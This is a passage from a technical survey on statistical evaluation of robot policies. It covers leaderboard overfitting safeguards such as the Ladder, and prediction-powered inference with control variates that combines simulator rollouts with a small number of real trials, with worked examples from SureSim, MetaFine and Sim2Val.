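In the experiment with random labels, this prevented overfitting to the holdout set. In theory, the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set. But *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes that the number of bad models the program can catch grows only with the square of that size.

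The guarantee is of little use for a few hundred robot trials. The formula in the proof requires about 14 million held-out results to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth, with a budget for ten bad models and a 5% chance of any error. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 held-out results and looser settings. Most robot developers have far fewer results than that, but they can still follow the principle of looking at stored results as little as possible.

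*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies the same principle to machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its algorithm shows a team a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. For two policies near 75% success with 100 independent stored results each, this margin would be about 6 percentage points.

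This makes it hard to benefit from small, lucky differences. On an ordinary leaderboard, a team could submit random guesses, keep those that happened to score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With 4,000 labels, 400 random submissions would give an apparent accuracy of about 57%. After k submissions scored on n labels, an ordinary leaderboard's error can be as large as roughly √(k/n), while the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n. The protection is weaker if one team has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed to keep the error small grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

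Overfitting can be small even without such protection. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a contest on the website Kaggle to predict the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 photographs, and the final ranking used another 8,400 whose results the teams couldn't see. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public photographs than on the hidden ones, which is the opposite of overfitting, but the difference could have been due to chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that people often use a leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one, which has much the same effect as the Ladder.

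This was only one contest, and Kaggle users have often complained of inflated public scores. Robot tests are also much smaller. If 100 equally good models, each 75% accurate and with unrelated errors, took the same test of 3,600 examples, luck would inflate the top score by about 1.8 points. For 100 robot policies with the same 75% success rate and only 50 trials each, it would inflate the top score by about 15 points.

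## Combining simulator scores with a small number of real trials

A developer who has run a few real trials of a policy usually also has many simulator rollouts of it. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The simulator rollouts make the estimate more precise, and the real trials correct the simulator's bias. One of their examples was galaxy classification, where people label a few images and a computer model labels the rest.

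### The prediction-powered estimate

The developer draws scenes at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. In n of them, the policy runs both on the real robot and in the simulator. In another N scenes, it runs only in the simulator. Write Y for the real result in a scene and f for the simulator's prediction. The estimate is

(average of f over the N simulator-only scenes) + (average of Y − f over the n paired scenes)

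Suppose the simulator predicts 72% success over 1,000 scenes. In 30 further scenes it predicts 21 successes (70%), but the real robot succeeds in 18 (60%). The simulator was 10 percentage points too high in those 30 scenes, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 72 − 10, or 62%.

The same calculation can start from the real result. The robot succeeded in 60% of the paired scenes. In simulation, it succeeded slightly less often in those scenes than in the other 1,000, which suggests that the paired scenes were slightly harder than usual. The method therefore raises the estimate from 60% to 62%.

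The estimate is unbiased because the simulator's bias cancels out. The simulator's predictions average J + b, where J is the policy's real value and b is the simulator's bias for that policy. The real results average J, so Y − f averages −b, and adding this to the average prediction gives J, whatever the size of b. This holds for any policy and simulator that the developer fixed before the paired trials. If a simulator predicted success every time, it would do no harm, because the estimate would equal the real success rate in the paired scenes.

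Like the doubly robust estimates described earlier, this method corrects a model's predictions using the model's errors on real outcomes. But it doesn't need action probabilities, because the real results come from running the policy under test.

### Choosing how much weight to give the simulator

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the simulator's verdicts have nothing to do with what happens in each scene, adding and subtracting them only adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight, λ:

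(average of Y) + λ × (average of f over the simulator-only scenes − average of f over the paired scenes)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 removes the simulator from it. The two averages of f have the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance.

Statisticians have long used the same idea under the name of control variates. They reduce the noise in one average by adjusting it with a second, correlated quantity whose average they know. Here the simulator's prediction is the second quantity, and the extra scenes provide a good estimate of its average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the best weight is

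λ = N/(N + n) × ρ × (standard deviation of Y) / (standard deviation of f)

where ρ is the correlation between Y and f from scene to scene. With this weight, the standard error is

(standard deviation of Y)/√n × √(1 − ρ²N/(N + n))

If a policy's true success rate is 60%, an estimate from 30 real trials alone has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points. The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 simulated scenes, assuming the simulated results vary as much as the real ones. The last column gives the number of real trials needed to reach the same precision without a simulator.

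| Correlation, ρ | Standard error, λ = 1 | Best λ | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 8.9 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 10.7 | 0.29 | 8.5 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 0.49 | 7.8 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 5.5 | 79 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 0.87 | 4.1 | 140 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the simulator saves 49 real trials, or more than three hours of robot time at the pace Sandhu and colleagues measured. At a correlation of 0.3, it saves three trials, and the unweighted estimate is worse than one from the real trials alone. Running more than 1,000 simulated scenes barely helps. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error at a correlation of 0.8 would be 5.4 points. To reduce it further, the developer needs more real trials or a simulator that predicts individual scenes better.

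In practice, the developer must estimate the best λ from the paired results. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the weighted estimate is guaranteed to be no worse than real data alone only as the sample becomes large, and thirty pairs is too few to rely on that guarantee. If the true correlation is 0.3, the measured one will have a standard error of about 0.17, so the chosen weight could easily be far from the best one. A developer who has tested similar policies before could instead use those results to set λ in advance.

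### Correlation across scenes and across policies

The correlation in these formulas is computed across scenes for a single policy, and measures how well simulator scores predict which scenes the policy will fail in. The correlations of 0.9 and above described earlier are computed across policies, and measure whether policies with higher simulator scores also have higher real success rates. Either correlation can be high while the other is zero.

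Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of success in every scene, and its failures are random. A perfect simulator would also give it a 60% chance in every scene, but the simulated failures would be independent of the real ones, so the scene-level correlation would be zero. If the simulator were equally good for other policies, its long-run scores would match their real success rates exactly, and the policy-level correlation would be 1.

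More often, some scenes are harder than others. If the chance of success is 90% in half the scenes and 30% in the rest, results from one rollout per scene in a perfect simulator have a correlation of about 0.38 with the real results. Averaging many simulator rollouts from each scene raises this to 0.61 by removing the random variation in the simulator's results. With 30 real trials and 1,000 extra simulated scenes, this averaging reduces the standard error from 8.3 to 7.1 points without more real trials.

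Bias also limits the correlation when both results are pass or fail. If the simulator succeeds in 90% of scenes and the robot in 60%, the two must disagree in at least 30% of scenes, and their correlation can't exceed 0.41. The method removes such a simulator's average error but can't gain much precision from its scores.

Published validations of world models mostly measure agreement across policies. In GigaWorld-1, for example, Ma and colleagues use the correlation across policies as their main measure. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* calculates five measures of agreement, all from the overall success rates of six policies. A developer can't use such figures to predict how many real trials a simulator would save.

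*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports correlations across policies and across individual episodes. The researchers replayed the recorded actions from 105 real episodes, spanning seven policies, in their world model, and people judged the generated videos. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.61 across the seven policies. Across the 105 episodes, the correlation between individual outcomes was only 0.25, and the world model reproduced a third of the real successes. Even 0.25 may overstate how well the simulator predicts outcomes within a single policy, because it pools the policies. If one policy succeeds 20% of the time and another 80%, pooling equal numbers of their episodes produces a correlation of 0.36 even when the simulator gets both rates right but can't predict which of a policy's episodes will succeed. At a correlation of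 0.25, combining simulator scores with 30 real trials would give about the same precision as 32 real trials alone.

The error rates of other world models suggest similar scene-level correlations. After the CureWM repair described earlier, Cosmos Policy scored 30% of failing action sequences as successes and 38% of successful ones as failures. At those rates, the correlation would be about 0.31 for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time.

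A simulator with a high policy-level correlation and small biases can be as precise as hundreds of real trials, as calculated earlier. But this assumes the simulator is no more biased for the new policy than for the policies used in validation, which is doubtful if the new policy scored highest in a search or was trained inside the simulator. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption.

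### SureSim

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, published in October 2025 by Apurva Badithela and colleagues, applies the method to robot arms under the name SureSim. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n + N scenes at random from the conditions of interest.
2. Build a simulated copy of each scene and run the policy in all of them.
3. Choose n of the scenes at random and run the policy there on the real robot.
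4. Combine the results and calculate a confidence interval for the policy's average real score.

For the last step, SureSim uses WSR, the betting method from the comparison with N-SCORE. Its confidence interval is valid for any number of trials if the scores lie between fixed limits. Most textbook intervals are only approximately valid for small samples.

The experiments used a conventional physics simulator, ManiSkill3, rather than a learned one. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. The researchers tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for grasping an object without placing it. The second policy, π0, received further training on seven objects and had to put a named object in a box. The extra simulated scenes used 3D models from a public library, up to 700 for the first policy and about 2,100 for the second.

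To make the simulator's predictions less noisy, the researchers used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and in the real trials. For each real starting position, they also ran 20 simulations from slightly different positions around it and averaged the results.

Each test had 60 pairs and aimed for 90% confidence. The variances in the table are for scores from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the reduction in real tests compared with using real results alone.

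| Test | Scene-level correlation | Variance of real score | Variance of real minus simulated | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The third test left out the hardest starting position. π0 then had an average real score of 0.98, so there were few failures to predict, and subtracting the simulator's result made the data noisier. The extra noise matters less here because real trials alone already give a fairly precise estimate for a policy that nearly always succeeds.

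For the tomato policy, the average width of the interval fell from 18.7 points to 16. Based on the variances in the table, the reduction should have been about a quarter, not 14%. Some of the difference is probably because an interval that is valid for small samples has to allow for corrected scores well outside the range from 0 to 1. Each pair in this test was one object tried from five positions, so 60 pairs took 300 real rollouts. Averaging five rollouts removes some of the random variation from the real score, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than with single trials.

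Adding simulated scenes soon stopped narrowing the interval much. For π0 with four positions, the interval had almost reached its minimum width after 500 extra scenes. Badithela and colleagues also describe a hedged version, which allocates a quarter of the permitted error rate to an interval from the real trials alone. This limits the loss if the simulator is uninformative.

### MetaFine's hybrid protocol

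A developer using SureSim chooses the scenes, whereas in MetaFine, a May 2026 framework for testing precise manipulation, the organisation that runs the benchmark chooses them. He-Yang Xu and colleagues (2026) describe MetaFine in *Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation*, which is unrelated to the N-SCORE paper with the same main title.

The platform publishes the range of object positions and other conditions for a task, samples scenes from that range, and randomly picks the ones that every laboratory must also run on a real robot. A laboratory therefore can't choose scenes that suit its policy. The laboratory scans its workspace with a phone, and the platform turns the scan into a simulated copy. After the laboratory has run the simulated and real trials, the platform calculates the combined estimate and its confidence interval.

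The researchers tried this on a task in which an arm grasps an E-shaped block. They ran each of two policies in 1,000 simulated scenes and in three separate sets of 20 paired scenes. They ran another 300 real trials per policy as a reference.

| Policy | Real trials alone | Combined estimates | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

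The standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π0. The largest error fell from 10 to 6 points for π0.5 and from 5.3 to 3.3 points for π0.

These results look better than the method would usually produce here. For π0.5, the robot and the simulator both succeeded in 29 of the 60 paired scenes and both failed in 12. The robot alone succeeded in another 12, and the simulator alone in 7. The correlation is only 0.32, compared with 0.48 for π0. At these correlations, the unweighted estimate that MetaFine uses would have a standard error with 20 pairs of about 12.5 points for π0.5 and 11.3 for π0, compared with about 10.7 and 10.9 for real trials alone. Three sets per policy are too few to establish the typical gain, and the small spread in the combined estimates may be due in large part to luck. Choosing λ from the formula would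 be safer at these correlations, though the expected improvement would still be small.

### Control variates for cars and walking robots

The largest reductions so far in the number of real trials needed come from driving. Luo and colleagues used an internal simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, so every simulated scene was a copy of a real one with the same driving policy. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. At intersections, they had 138 paired scenes and 781 simulated ones. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between simulated and real values was 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real scenes.

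Such a high correlation is plausible for a distance in a scene rebuilt from the same drive, but it doesn't mean the simulator could predict rare crashes or whether a gripper will drop a cup. When the researchers used a low-compute driving simulation to predict the results of a more realistic one, the correlation for near-collisions (less than one second from impact) was only about 0.43.

Another experiment measured how well a four-legged robot followed commands to move at a given speed and direction. Across tests, the robot's error in the simulator had a correlation of 0.07 with its real error. Adding 400 simulated tests to 200 that were run both in simulation and on the real robot reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%.

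Luo and colleagues compensate for a weak simulator by training a second model to predict the real result from the simulator's result and a description of the scene. For the walking robot, they trained it on 50 of the paired tests, and the correlation rose to 0.62. The variance still fell by only about 6%, because those 50 pairs could no longer count towards the estimate. Training the second model on other data leaves all the pairs available for the estimate. In the driving simulations, a model trained only on other kinds of traffic scene still improved the correlation.

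The control-variate intervals in *Sim2Val* can be unreliable with small samples. Badithela and colleagues tested intervals calculated this way on artificial data with a known average. When the correlation was high and there were many simulated results, the intervals sometimes contained that average less often than they should have. SureSim's intervals met their coverage target throughout.

### Real scenes that are not a random sample

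The estimate is unbiased only if the paired scenes and the simulator-only scenes come from the same distribution. Suppose half of all scenes are cluttered and half are tidy. The simulator overestimates success by 35 points in cluttered scenes and by 5 points in tidy ones, so its average bias is 20 points. If the paired trials are run only in tidy scenes, the correction will be 5 points instead of 20. The estimate will then be 15 points too high, and running more trials in tidy scenes won't reduce the error.

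The simplest fix is to make one list of scenes and use a random number generator to choose which ones get real trials, as SureSim and MetaFine both specify. Replacing a scene because it is awkward to set up would make the selection no longer random.

A developer can run more real trials in difficult scenes if it sets the sampling probabilities in advance and weights the results accordingly. If cluttered scenes are half of all scenes but 80% of the real trials, each cluttered result gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each tidy one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines such weights with control variates, because tests of automated vehicles deliberately include many dangerous situations.

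SureSim's experiments only approximated a random draw. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the extra simulated objects came from a different source than the 120 real ones. The researchers removed models whose category or shape had no counterpart among the real objects. In the test with four positions, π0 still averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. If the extra objects really were harder, the combined estimate would be almost 5 points too low for objects like the real ones.

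Matching simulated scenes to real ones should be easier with a video world model, because a photograph of the starting scene is enough to begin a rollout. A developer could arrange and photograph many scenes, then run the real robot in a random subset. Someone would still have to arrange the objects each time, and computer-edited photographs would bring back the problem of mismatched scenes.

### A simulator tuned on the same trials

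The correction also fails if the simulator was trained on the paired results. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a world model on 30 real trials until it reproduces all 30 outcomes. The average of Y − f is then zero. If the model still overestimates success by 20 points in new scenes, the combined estimate will be 20 points too high, and its standard error will look very small because the model matches every paired trial.

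This could easily happen in the methods described earlier that retrain a world model on the policy's latest real rollouts. It can also happen on a smaller scale when a developer tries several judges or sampling settings and keeps the one that best matches the paired trials. Developers can avoid this by using some real trials for tuning, then freezing the simulator and the judge and running new trials for the correction. Estimating λ from the paired results causes a much milder version of the problem. Luo and colleagues describe that bias as very small and suggest using separate data to remove it.

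Tuning the simulator is safe if the tuning never uses the real results. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the lighting in their simulator until the policy performed as well as possible there. This could have made the simulator too optimistic, but the paired trials would correct for that.

### Choosing the best policy by its combined estimate

A combined estimate is unbiased for one policy chosen in advance. If the developer calculates it for ten policies and reports the highest, the reported score will be too high on average (the winner's curse). Suppose all ten policies have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 30 paired trials in its own scenes. With real trials alone, the top score would be about 13.8 points too high on average. With 1,000 simulated scenes per policy and a correlation of 0.8, the top combined estimate would be about 8.5 points too high. With a correlation of 0.3, it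 would be 13.1 points too high, so the simulator would hardly help.

This overestimate comes only from sampling noise, so more paired trials reduce it. The developer can also correct for it afterwards with the method of Andrews and colleagues. The method applies here because combined estimates centre on J, whereas raw simulator scores, for which it failed, centre on J + b. It also needs enough paired trials for the estimates to be roughly normal.

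A more dependable fix is to test the chosen policy on a final sample that wasn't used to choose it, as recommended earlier for real trials, and to include simulated scenes in that sample. After choosing a policy, the developer draws 30 new paired scenes at random and combines them with 1,000 new simulated ones, without changing the simulator, the judge or λ. At a correlation of 0.8, the resulting estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points and no winner's curse. A developer who wants to check the results after every trial and stop early still needs a sequential test.
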